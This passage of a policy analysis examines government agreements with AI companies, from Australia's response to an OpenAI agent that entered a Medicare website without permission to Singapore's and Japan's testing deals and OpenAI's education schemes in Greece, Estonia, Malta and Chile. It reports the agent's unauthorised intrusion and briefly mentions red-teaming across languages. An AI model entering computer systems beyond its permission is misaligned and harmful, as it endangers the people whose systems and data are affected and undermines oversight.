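The closest clause is 2.1, under which the parties "intend" to hold "technical exchanges and collaborations" with public bodies such as the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI could have complied with it by meeting the institute in late August and discussing the risks of AI agents in general terms, without mentioning Medicare. Ministers could have quoted the company's commitment to "upholding Australia's laws and values" in response to the intrusion itself, but that commitment doesn't cover what a company should do afterwards. The remaining clauses cover data centres, the economy, skills and the public service.

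Officials had put crisis reporting on the agenda of a technical meeting with Anthropic, but the signed text has nothing on the subject.

The best argument for a memorandum is that it might have helped informally. Staff who meet regularly know whom to call, and a message to someone at the institute would probably have reached the prime minister's office faster than one sent to a public inbox. That could have saved most of the government's nine days. It is less likely to have saved much of OpenAI's 29, because the company already had ways to reach the government and didn't use them.

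A clause that did require notice could be short. This one is invented:

> **Invented clause C:** The Company will notify the Institute within 72 hours of learning that one of its models has entered an Australian computer system without permission.

Under clause C, OpenAI would have had to report the entry by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it sent the email. The clause also applies to models that a company uses only internally. It would have no legal force in a memorandum, though, and the government would discover a breach only if the company eventually disclosed it or someone else noticed. The deadline runs from when the company learns of the entry, so a company with poor monitoring would rarely have to report anything.

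### The rapid review

On 24 September, the government launched a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for recommendations on AI companies' obligations to share information, including "notification requirements", and on whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. The AI Safety Institute, ASD and Services Australia took part, so the reviewers were partly examining their own response. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that departments also had to urgently check the security of their outdated computer systems.

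It is not entirely settled that OpenAI was free to keep quiet. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) said new regulations might add mandatory reporting by AI companies, modelled on recent laws that give firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. This implies that those laws did not already cover a company whose own software caused the intrusion. But Carly Kind, the privacy commissioner, worried that companies calling for regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". She mentioned cybersecurity rules in particular, though White does not report her naming one that would have required OpenAI to notify the government.

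On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not publish the findings or the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the main recommendations. The third is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. "Consider" is no firmer than the verbs in the memoranda, and by accepting the recommendation the government has committed itself only to considering mandatory reporting. EconoTimes pointed out that the recommendations create no new duty to report and set no date for one.

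The fourth recommendation concerns ways to make reporting easier, including for near misses. One option is to protect companies that disclose incidents, as Australia's "Limited Use" rules already do by restricting how agencies may use information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents. Such protection could encourage companies to report incidents they would otherwise keep from a regulator, but depending on how officials draft it, it could also help a careless company avoid the consequences.

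The eighth asks departments to consider changes to criminal law, including penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a new "failure to prevent" offence. The offence would apply to a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them.

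### The law planned for 2027

When ministers announced the recommendations, they went much further. They promised a dedicated AI safety regulator and said they would introduce legislation in 2027. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach their safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents.

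Other obligations under consideration would require companies to keep their systems secure throughout development, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. The security requirement matters most for a case like this one because it could cover a model that is never released to the public. When a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

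If parliament passes all this, Australia will be able to legally require the testing and notice that Anthropic and Microsoft did not promise in writing. Much depends on details that ministers have not settled. "Rapidly" could mean 72 hours or a month, and an independent check could range from a few days of testing the public product to a long examination of a model with its safeguards off.

The American reaction is also uncertain. The Trump administration already objects to Australia's rules on social media, and most of the companies the law would cover are American. Henry Fraser, who researches technology law at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that Australian ministers either do not expect a backlash or have decided that public concern at home matters more.

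The institute would also need many more capable staff than its early budget suggested. The review recommends only that the institute consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked of the people who would do the testing, "Where are those people in the plan?"

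## Singapore and Japan: agreements on evaluating Anthropic's models

Singapore signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 14 October 2026, three weeks after Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare website. Singapore already had experienced testers, so it was better able than Australia to use any access it got. But on the day of the signing, Anthropic told reporters that Singapore would not get priority access to its models before release.

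### What the Singapore memorandum covers

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, reported that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed for the company and Chng Kai Fong, permanent secretary of the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, signed for the government. They signed on the sidelines of Singapore International Cyber Week, a cybersecurity conference. Neither side appears to have published the text, so outsiders can't check whether its wording is closer to a firm commitment ("will") or an option ("may explore").

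According to Constantin, who draws on Anthropic's announcement, the two sides plan technical exchanges involving Singapore's "safety and assurance institutions" on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. The memorandum also covers responsible adoption of AI in government and business, and research on how people adopt it. Anthropic offered data from its Economic Index for this research, and also offered help with skills.

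Press accounts differ on the purpose of the exchanges. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to hold them "to evaluate its artificial intelligence models", which suggests that Singapore's specialists will examine Claude. Constantin describes evaluation as the topic of the exchanges, which could mean that specialists will only discuss how to test models. According to *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026), Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific, said that the memorandum covers testing and evaluation work. His statement supports Koh's account but doesn't specify which models Singapore will test or who will choose the tests.

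The two signatories also emphasised different things. Mann talked about safety institutes and said that when Anthropic trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are". Chng's published remarks were about trust, adoption and stronger capabilities in companies and agencies. In Australia, too, Anthropic emphasised safety testing more than the government did.

### Testing without early access

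Young and Yeo reported Sellitto as saying that the memorandum gives Singapore no priority in getting Anthropic's frontier models before they go on sale. This is clearer than the "priority technical access" that Google DeepMind promised Britain. Anthropic could still choose to show Singapore a particular model early.

Singapore can test a model from the day it goes on sale, which is enough for some purposes. For example, if a model refuses to write a fake loan offer when asked in English but writes one when asked in Malay, a tester with an ordinary account can find the problem and the company can fix it after release. Anthropic and Singaporean institutions have worked together on safety since 2023, including on a red-teaming project in which testers tried to make Anthropic's models misbehave in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil.

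The government can also test the services it builds on a model. If a ministry wants to offer the public an assistant that runs on Claude, it sets the launch date and can test the assistant for as long as it likes.

Singapore's institute may be able to get deeper access after release through Anthropic's cyber verification programme. Koh reported Sellitto as saying that any organisation, including those in Singapore, can apply. A tester admitted to the programme might get a model with looser safeguards on cybersecurity. But the institute would be applying on the same terms as a private security firm, and Anthropic would decide whether to accept it.

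Without early access, the institute can't warn anyone about a dangerous model before it goes on sale. Findings after release still have some value, as the American testers' work on ChatGPT Agent showed, but a patch is much less useful if people who want to build a biological weapon have already been using the model for a month.

Singapore's officials argued for early access in June, four months before the signing. Anthropic had limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected firms. Commenting on that decision, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that works on AI testing and governance, said that earlier access "will allow trusted partners to strengthen defences" (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). It is not known whether the ministry then asked Anthropic, without success, to treat Singapore as a trusted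 partner, or never asked.

A law might not have solved the problem quickly. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents and request access to frontier models, but Constantin reported that it had struggled to get them, including for Anthropic's Mythos. She also cited a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside reviewers may publish. The text of the Singapore agreement isn't public, so it is unclear whether the institute could publish a finding that Anthropic disliked.

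### Singapore's testers

Singapore will not try to build the largest frontier models, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in his 2026 budget speech, according to MLex. It has instead worked on testing models built by others. It has an AI Safety Institute, and IMDA works alongside it on tests and standards.

Singapore's most distinctive published work concerns language. It and Japan tested whether the guardrails on large language models hold up when people write in languages other than English. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes the test as part of the international network of safety institutes, in which Singapore co-leads testing and evaluation. Singapore also helped lead the network's 2025 exercise on AI agents, in which Australia took part. Testing in other languages is a sensible speciality for a smaller state, because American companies have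 less reason to test thoroughly in Malay or Tamil than in English, and Singapore has the speakers and local knowledge to do it well.

GovInsider also describes a pilot that brings together firms that sell AI testing and firms that are deploying generative AI. The ministry wants the results to shape future standards and help a market for independent testing grow. The approach gives a small state more testers than it could employ itself, and they can examine how a bank's chatbot treats customers without access to an unreleased model.

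Singapore and Britain signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI safety in November 2024, as MDDI announced in *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*. The memorandum's aims include sharing information between the two countries' safety institutes and developing testing frameworks together, according to Rahmat Lim's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to strengthen global AI safety and governance*, a law firm's summary. British testers could also teach Singapore methods it has had little chance to practise, such as examining unreleased models with their safeguards off.

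Young and Yeo reported that in the week of the signing, Anthropic also held a session in Singapore with the AI Safety Institute to train experts from government and civil society in evaluating models and assessing their risks. The company knows its models better than anyone, so the training is probably good. It would be a problem only if the institute came to rely on the company's methods, because an outside test is most useful when it covers things the developer didn't think of.

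### Agreements with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Singapore has also signed memoranda with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which are competitors or partners of Anthropic. The terms below come from MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026), a joint release by Google and MDDI, and Lee's report on the Microsoft agreement.

| Company | Government party | Testing and access to models | Adoption and investment |
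|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MDDI | Nothing in the announcement | More than S$300 million; an applied AI lab with over 200 roles; training for engineers and teachers; applications for citizens |
| Google | MDDI | Google DeepMind to research safety benchmarks with IMDA | AI for health, science and education; engineers to help local companies |
| Microsoft | IMDA | The two sides to "explore ways to access" frontier models for testing, and to develop tests together | Exchange of good practice and governance frameworks |
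| Anthropic | MDDI | Technical exchanges on evaluation, standards and incident response; no priority access | Skills, research on adoption, use in government and business |

OpenAI's memorandum with Singapore of 20 May 2026 is about industrial policy. It provides S$300 million (about US$235 million) to strengthen Singapore's AI ecosystem and establishes OpenAI's first lab outside the United States. The lab's engineers will help local organisations use OpenAI's models, particularly in public services, finance, healthcare and digital infrastructure. Singapore obtained specific commitments on money and jobs, which are much easier to check than a promise to cooperate, but apparently none on testing.

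Google's memorandum is also mostly about adoption. On safety, Google DeepMind is developing tests with IMDA and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks. The tests cover several languages and both text and other media. Google and three Singaporean agencies have also published findings from a sandbox where they tried out computer-operating agents on tasks such as software testing and applying for social assistance. Officials can use a released product in such trials to learn how an agent behaves when it handles a real form.

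The Microsoft memorandum, which IMDA signed on 12 June, is the only one of the four whose reported terms mention access to frontier models for testing. But "explore ways to access" is weak wording, and Microsoft is an odd company to ask for it. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading developer in the way that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but pointed out that it has its own models and sells access to many others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, through its cloud service. Microsoft can make it easier to test the models it resells, but it presumably can't provide an unreleased Claude model without Anthropic's consent. The joint work on tests may be more useful. Kiren Kumar, IMDA's deputy chief executive, said that it "goes beyond developing policy frameworks" and involves building benchmarks and tools, as TechNode Global reported.

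### Investor, customer and host

Singapore has closer financial ties to Anthropic than most states that sign a memorandum. GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, first invested in the company in September 2025, in a US$13 billion funding round. It led a US$30 billion round in February 2026. Both figures are totals for all investors. GIC is also a partner in Anthropic's data centres, according to a press release from the asset manager Macquarie.

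A large investor can usually get a meeting with a company's management, and Anthropic has reason to keep GIC's owner, the Singapore state, happy. But the state also gains when Anthropic's value rises. Koh reported that a stock market listing could value the company at up to US$2 trillion. If Singapore's institute found a serious flaw in Claude just before the listing, publishing it could cost GIC a great deal of money. There is no sign that GIC took part in negotiating the memorandum or has influenced any test. Even so, a clear rule that the institute may publish without asking GIC or Anthropic would make its findings more credible.

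The government is also a customer. More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital services, use Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and maintaining software. They learn how the model fails in daily work, and the government could take its business elsewhere. But that business is probably small for Anthropic, and switching gets harder as more staff organise their work around the tool. The ministry's policy of keeping several providers makes a threat to switch more credible.

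Anthropic may value Singapore's reputation more than the sales it makes there. Dale Finlay, who runs the company's business in Southeast Asia, praised the government's "years of work testing and evaluating models" and said that customers there hold AI to a high standard. A company that sells to banks benefits if a careful government is seen using its product. This gives Singapore bargaining power, which was most useful before the signing.

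Anthropic's new Singapore office gives the country's testers little extra access to the people who build Claude. On the day it opened, Anthropic was advertising 12 local jobs in fields such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance, and had no plans yet for a research operation there. But a dozen jobs are also too few for the government to worry much about losing them, whereas OpenAI's 200 roles could make a minister hesitate to criticise OpenAI.

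Mann also said Anthropic was working as quickly as it could to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, but gave no date. Local hosting might help organisations that need to keep their data in the country, but, as in Australia, it would not protect them from another American export order.

An opposition politician, Kenneth Tiong, asked in parliament how the government would secure access to frontier models if the United States restricted it further. MDDI (2026) answered on 7 July that frontier models help with specific tasks, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these tasks are a small share of demand. It said export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access, so Singapore would use what remained available and work with multiple providers. This approach is realistic for a small country, but it helps safety testers less, because they most need to examine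 the newest models.

Anthropic's lobbying makes its relationship with Singapore more delicate. The company bars Chinese-owned firms from its frontier models wherever they are registered, and it has lobbied the US government for broader export controls. Constantin noted that American rules do not restrict Singapore, and that OpenAI and Google had been selling advanced AI to the Singaporean arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. If the US banned such sales, companies in Singapore would be directly affected.

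### What Singapore's leaders asked for

In the weeks around the signing, Singapore's ministers asked for more than the memorandum is known to contain. On 26 September the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause but wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). On 12 October Wong called for an independent global body that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten the requirements on them (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*).

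The next day K. Shanmugam, the minister who coordinates national security, described what Singapore and other countries had asked of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Chee (2026), in *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*, quotes him saying that governments need to know about an incident "in real time". He cited Australia's experience, though Singapore's agencies had received no reports of attacks by unsupervised agents. Asked whether the companies had agreed, he said they had generally been cooperative but it was "a work in progress".

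Shanmugam acknowledged that his position was weak, saying "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies" (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026). He also compared advanced AI security tools to powerful weapons and favoured care over who gets them. That argument supports restricted releases like Anthropic's, but it also means Singapore has to show that it should be among those trusted with access.

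Sellitto replied at Anthropic's press conference on 14 October that the company was committed to sharing information about incidents with governments "as quickly as we responsibly can". That is vaguer than the "matter of days" that Anthropic's head of safeguards had mentioned in Sydney eight days earlier, and Anthropic would judge what was responsible. A company can have good reasons to wait, for example until the owner of a hacked system has fixed the flaw, but OpenAI could have used the same phrase to defend its four weeks of silence. Sellitto reportedly gave a more general reply about Wong's global body, saying that Anthropic was committed to helping governments understand and regulate the technology.

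Unlike Australia's, the memorandum covers incidents. But an exchange about incident response could mean planning how to react to a breach, without any promise to report one.

Two weeks later, at a meeting of leaders on 28 October, Wong proposed a way to learn about failures that depends less on the companies. He said that what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also run into serious failures and near misses. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what to report, then test ways to share the information securely, before considering a wider system. Wong took the idea from aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes.

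The pilot would not need Anthropic's or OpenAI's permission, because a hospital or ministry can describe what went wrong on its own systems. But it would miss incidents that the victims don't notice themselves, such as the one at Services Australia.

### Japan's agreement on evaluation methods

Japan reached an agreement with Anthropic about a year before Singapore did. In autumn 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, visited Tokyo to open the company's first Asia-Pacific office, met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, and signed a Memorandum of Cooperation with the Japan AI Safety Institute. Ministries signed for Singapore and Australia, but in Japan Anthropic signed with the testing body itself, which should make it easier for specialists on both sides to agree on practical work.

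Anthropic says it agreed with Japan to "collaborate on AI evaluation methodologies" and to monitor emerging trends in the field. Methodologies cover choices such as how to score a model's answers or how many times to repeat a question. Working on them together can be valuable because institutes that use different methods get results that can't be compared. But the two sides can develop a method together without Japan ever testing a Claude model before release.

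In the same announcement, Anthropic cited the American and British institutes' joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 as an example of international cooperation, but it did not promise Japan a similar test. Yet when Anthropic announced its Australian memorandum, it grouped Japan with the United States and Britain in a sentence about early access and information sharing. Japan's institute may have had more access than the 2025 announcement suggests, or Anthropic may have been describing three different arrangements together, with early access for some institutes and information for others.

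There is little public evidence of what the agreement has produced. Japan's joint tests with Singapore and others were part of the international network's work, and the network published its exercise on agents in July 2025, before Amodei signed the agreement. Those tests show that Japan's institute has useful skills, but they can't be counted as results of its cooperation with Anthropic.

South Korea's later agreement looks more specific. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the Ministry of Science and ICT in June 2026, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity* reported that it includes evaluating models in Korean and sharing information about cyber threats. Both commitments are specific enough to check later. Anthropic (2026) announced the memorandum together with its new Seoul office, as it had done in Tokyo and would do in Singapore. The timing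 suited Anthropic, which already had customers in these countries and wanted more, and it gave the governments an opportunity to ask for firmer terms on testing.

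## Greece, Malta and Chile: OpenAI agreements on schools, citizens and civil servants

OpenAI's agreements mainly aim to get more teachers in Greece, citizens in Malta and civil servants in Chile to use its products. They involve little testing, which was central to Anthropic's agreements with Singapore and Japan. But many more people will notice OpenAI's agreements, because they affect which tools people use at school, at work and at home.

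### OpenAI for Countries

All three agreements are part of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for working with governments. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs it. OpenAI (2026) describes the programme's purpose as helping governments move from "early AI interest to strategic national adoption". Each country chooses its own priorities, such as education, public services or support for start-ups. For some countries, the programme also includes data-centre projects.

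Sources differ on how many members the programme has. When Chile joined in November 2026, El Mercurio's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (GDA, 2026) reported that ten other countries had already signed, including South Korea, Britain, Italy, Ireland, Australia and Germany. Ten is too few, because the programme's education branch had nine members by May, not counting Malta and Britain. The list also includes Australia, although OpenAI's only known memorandum with a government there is with the state of South Australia.

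The education branch, Education for Countries, began in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) named Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Italy's conference of university rectors as the first members. Singapore joined on 20 May, and OpenAI planned to announce another group later in the year. Members get ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for schools and universities, along with teacher training and research on how AI affects learning.

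OpenAI says it created the branch because of a "capability overhang", meaning that AI tools can do much more than most people use them for. Schools and universities are a good place to close that gap and to find future customers, though OpenAI doesn't mention the second benefit.

### Greece: a pilot that starts with teachers

Greece was one of the first countries to agree to use ChatGPT Edu in its schools. According to OpenAI (2025), the partnership's four members divided the work between two memoranda. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis and several ministers signed the first, on schools, with OpenAI and the Onassis Foundation, a charity, on 5 September 2025. The development minister was to sign the second, on start-ups, the next day with OpenAI and Endeavor Greece, which supports entrepreneurs. *Greece, OpenAI agree deal to boost innovation in schools, small businesses*, a Reuters report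 by Sekularac, describes only one memorandum, covering both subjects.

The pilot began with upper-secondary teachers, whom the organisers were to choose from different regions and social backgrounds. In the first phase, teachers learn what AI can do and how to use it in their own work. The Onassis Foundation runs the pilot day to day, and OpenAI helps design the training and provides technical support.

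Starting with teachers makes sense. OpenAI said that the number of Greeks using ChatGPT each week had grown sevenfold in a year and that nearly 60% of users were under 35, so many pupils had probably started using it before their teachers did. A teacher who has used ChatGPT for a term is better able to spot an essay that a pupil didn't write.

A task force from the prime minister's office, the education ministry and the Onassis Foundation oversees the pilot. OpenAI does not list itself as a member, which is good because a supplier shouldn't judge its own product. The company expects the programme to spread across the school system after "successful outcomes", but its announcement doesn't define success. If teachers saved two hours a week but their pupils learned no more than before, the company and the ministry could reasonably disagree about whether to expand it.

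By May 2026, the start-up programme had chosen 21 companies from 240 applications, according to OpenAI (2026). The companies get credits for using OpenAI's technology, advice from its engineers and a visit to its headquarters in San Francisco. OpenAI says one aim is to stop Greek talent leaving the country, but it will take years to tell whether that works. A start-up that builds its product on OpenAI's models also becomes a customer once the credits run out. The May update includes no figures for the Greek schools.

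In its announcement, OpenAI promises advice on safe classroom use and compliance with European data protection law, but doesn't offer Greece a part in testing models, notice of incidents, or access to data on how people use ChatGPT.

### Estonia's study of 20,000 students

Estonia's school programme, AI Leap, uses a similar product but has a much better plan for finding out whether it works. The education minister, Kristina Kallas, announced it in February 2025, aiming to give 20,000 secondary-school students ChatGPT Edu from that September. She opened talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription*.

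By January 2026, ChatGPT Edu had reached more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers in Estonia. In May, OpenAI gave lower figures of over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, probably because the January total included universities.

The University of Tartu and Stanford University are working with AI Leap and OpenAI to study how AI affects these students' learning in real classrooms. The study follows 20,000 students over time. OpenAI has promised to share the findings publicly, and the head of AI Leap, Ivo Visak, says the research covers risks as well as benefits. Such a study could show, for example, that students who plan every essay with ChatGPT get worse at planning one alone, which a survey asking whether they liked the tool would not reveal.

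The study will be hard to interpret. AI Leap wants every high-school student to have equal access, so the researchers may struggle to find similar students who don't use AI. They could compare students who use ChatGPT a lot with those who rarely do, but the two groups may have differed from the start. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcements how the researchers deal with this. The company also has an interest in the result, since it supplies the product and, in this programme, its own tools for measuring learning. Involving two universities should help, provided they can publish a result that OpenAI dislikes.

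By May 2026, OpenAI had mostly reported how many people had used its tools and what they thought of them. It had reported no learning results from any member.

| Country | What OpenAI reported in May 2026 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers reached | Access |
| Jordan | Over 1 million students and 100,000 teachers "engaged" with Siraj, an AI education assistant | Use, though perhaps only once |
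| Kazakhstan | 84,000 educators trained; 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month | Training and use, at about 34 prompts per active user |
| Slovakia | More than nine in ten educators in an early university survey felt more productive and saved around five hours a week | Educators' own estimates |

The Kazakh figure also shows that OpenAI can count what teachers do with its product. Outside researchers could use such data to see whether students ask for explanations or just for answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Estonian researchers get such data.

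### Malta: a free year after a two-hour course

Citizens and residents of Malta aged 14 or over can take a free online course of about two hours, in Maltese or English, and then get a year's paid subscription to an AI tool. The Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026) announced the scheme on 16 May, with a choice of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot. OpenAI's announcement that day, about bringing "ChatGPT Plus to all citizens", didn't mention Microsoft.

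The University of Malta wrote the course with the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), a government agency. Seychell, the lead researcher, says in *The philosophy behind Malta's national AI literacy programme* that the course favours no supplier and deals with bias, privacy and misinformation throughout. The course also covers when not to use AI, and advises anyone in a personal crisis to turn to a human.

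More than 29,000 people started Malta's AI for Everyone course in its first seven weeks, according to BusinessNow.mt's *15,839 complete AI for Everyone programme since its launch*. The 15,839 who finished got a subscription, but the minister who gave parliament the figures apparently didn't say how many chose ChatGPT. This is a good start for a voluntary course, but the finishers were equivalent to less than 3% of Malta's roughly 574,000 residents.

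The government appears to be paying for the subscriptions, partly from a €100 million budget for digital technology. Emerging Europe reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the price, and put the retail value at around US$130 million if every resident took part. The actual bill is probably far smaller. ChatGPT Plus normally costs €23 a month, according to heise online's *Malta's residents can use OpenAI or Microsoft AI for free*, so a year of the first 15,839 subscriptions would have cost about €4.4 million at list price, and a government buying thousands would expect a discount.

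The first subscriptions will end in spring 2027. In GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?*, MDIA's chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, said the government had not decided whether to fund a second year but might do so if the first went well. If it doesn't, people can pay for their own subscriptions or go back to the free version. Emerging Europe asks why, in that case, the state paid for subscriptions at all. Brincat calls the subscription a "carrot" to get people through the course. If so, it has served its purpose once they finish, and a shorter subscription might have worked nearly as well.

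The rules on personal data are less clear. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to its services for individuals, including ChatGPT Plus, and each user makes a contract with the company by accepting them. So a Maltese pensioner who claims a subscription is probably an ordinary OpenAI customer whose bill the state pays, while a Greek teacher uses a product with extra security and controls for institutions. Malta may have negotiated additional protections, but Emerging Europe reported that the government and OpenAI had not fully published the terms for storing people's prompts and using them for training.

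The magazine also worries that Malta links people's use of ChatGPT to their national identity, because they register with an electronic ID. Under the published arrangements, people use the ID to take the course, and those who finish get an email with access to the tool they chose. The state therefore knows who took the course, which is a narrower concern, but nothing suggests that it can read their chats.

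Malta will get useful research data from the course rather than from ChatGPT. Each learner gets an anonymous profile covering five areas, including understanding how AI works and judging when to use it. Researchers can compare these profiles by age, gender, region and education, and MDIA could then offer more training where a group is weak. Seychell plans to publish the method so that other countries can use it. He acknowledges that researchers can learn little from the data about people who stop halfway, and almost nothing about those who never start.

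Neither OpenAI nor the Maltese government mentioned model testing or notice of incidents when they announced the scheme. OpenAI also didn't promise Malta any data on how its citizens use ChatGPT.

### Chile: three pages and a public dispute

Chile's science minister, Lincolao, signed a memorandum with Sam Altman in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, and OpenAI announced it the next day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, quotes the company as writing that the memorandum "sets no investment or purchasing commitment". By contrast, Singapore's memorandum with OpenAI in May came with a promise of more than S$300 million.

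El Mercurio obtained the three-page text of the Chilean agreement. The two sides will explore using OpenAI products in government, including ChatGPT Edu, the programming tool Codex, and tools for health and cybersecurity. They also plan to train civil servants and support start-ups. The document rules out any commitment to minimum purchases or to infrastructure in Chile, and leaves the terms for handling data to future contracts.

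The most specific provision is for monthly working meetings between OpenAI and the ministry. That is easier to check than the "technical exchanges" in Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, which have no schedule. The meetings could help the ministry understand what it might buy, and they will give OpenAI regular contact with a possible customer. A joint team will set goals and write the first work plan, so OpenAI will help decide what Chile needs before offering to sell it products. According to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026), the first stage is free, but public bodies will have to pay for specific projects.

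The US government has an interest in those sales too. Constantin reported that the Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program backs the memorandum. ("SI" presumably stands for "super intelligence".) The programme helps American AI companies win business abroad, and OpenAI is one of its main partners.

Opposition politicians objected almost immediately. Gael Yeomans, a member of parliament who leads the left-wing Frente Amplio, asked whether OpenAI would get Chileans' data and for what purpose. Lincolao replied that a memorandum transfers no data and only allows the two sides to explore and talk. Data would change hands only through a purchase or a tender, she said in Puranoticia's *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026).

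She seems to be right about the text. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) also reported that it doesn't authorise access to state databases. But the researcher Claudia López raised the concern there that later contracts could concentrate citizens' information with one supplier, and the minister's answer doesn't settle that.

El Mostrador's *Acuerdo del Gobierno con OpenAI bajo la lupa* (2026) reported that the memorandum also contains confidentiality terms. Jaime Araya, another member of parliament, argued that a public body should be especially open when it signs with a multinational without a competition. He asked the comptroller general, who checks the legality of government acts, to examine whether Lincolao had the power to sign. 24 Horas' *Contraloría oficia a Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI y pide antecedentes* (2026) reported that the comptroller gave the ministry ten working days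 to provide information. Some confidentiality is normal, for example to protect the details of a security flaw, but it is harder to justify if it keeps the public from learning what the two sides discuss at their monthly meetings.

El Mercurio's account of the text mentions no testing of OpenAI's models, no duty to report incidents and no access to usage data. Less than two months before Lincolao signed, Australians had learned of the Medicare incident, which OpenAI had taken four weeks to report. California sued OpenAI over another break-in by its agents on the day he signed. A clause on incidents would have been an obvious request, and Chile would not have needed an experienced testing institute for it.

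The science ministry may also struggle to manage the agreement. Its deputy minister resigned three days after the signing, following weeks of disagreement with Lincolao, and the government's spokesman admitted that the ministry hadn't worked as hoped. Such a ministry would find it hard to write a good tender for AI services, especially while meeting one likely bidder every month.

### Cheap access and dependence on one supplier

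Seychell's argument about training is a better case for these agreements than cheap access, because ChatGPT already has a free version and many people use it. In Malta, 46.5% of the population was using generative AI before the programme began. Almost 30% of Maltese workers used generative AI at work in 2025, nearly double the EU average, but only about a fifth of companies had formally adopted AI, so many employees were using chatbots without telling their employers. A clerk who pastes a confidential letter into a personal account creates a risk with or without a government agreement, and two hours of training might prevent it.

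Training can also reach people who would otherwise be left out. Before the national launch, MDIA trained trusted older residents to help their neighbours through the course in parish halls. This depends little on OpenAI, though, and a government could pay for the training without the subscriptions.

Patricio Cofré, head of data and AI work at the consultancy EY, told the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio that training officials could simplify paperwork and improve public services, provided there were clear rules on data and measurable results. The memorandum postpones the rules on data, and no targets appear in the published accounts of it.

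Critics worry most that people will become dependent on a tool while it is free and then pay to keep it. Pierre-Carl Langlais, co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, told Emerging Europe that the Maltese deal resembled how Amazon and Microsoft built their cloud businesses: "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked".

How serious this is depends on who is using the tool. A Maltese citizen can open an account with a competitor in a few minutes and would mainly lose old chats and some habits. A school system would have more to redo, since it may have trained thousands of teachers on one product and written lessons around it. The problem is worst for a ministry that builds a service such as its permit system on an OpenAI model. To switch, it would have to rebuild and retest the system while people were still applying for permits. Langlais's comparison with cloud services therefore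 probably fits Chile's possible future contracts better than the Maltese subscriptions that prompted it.

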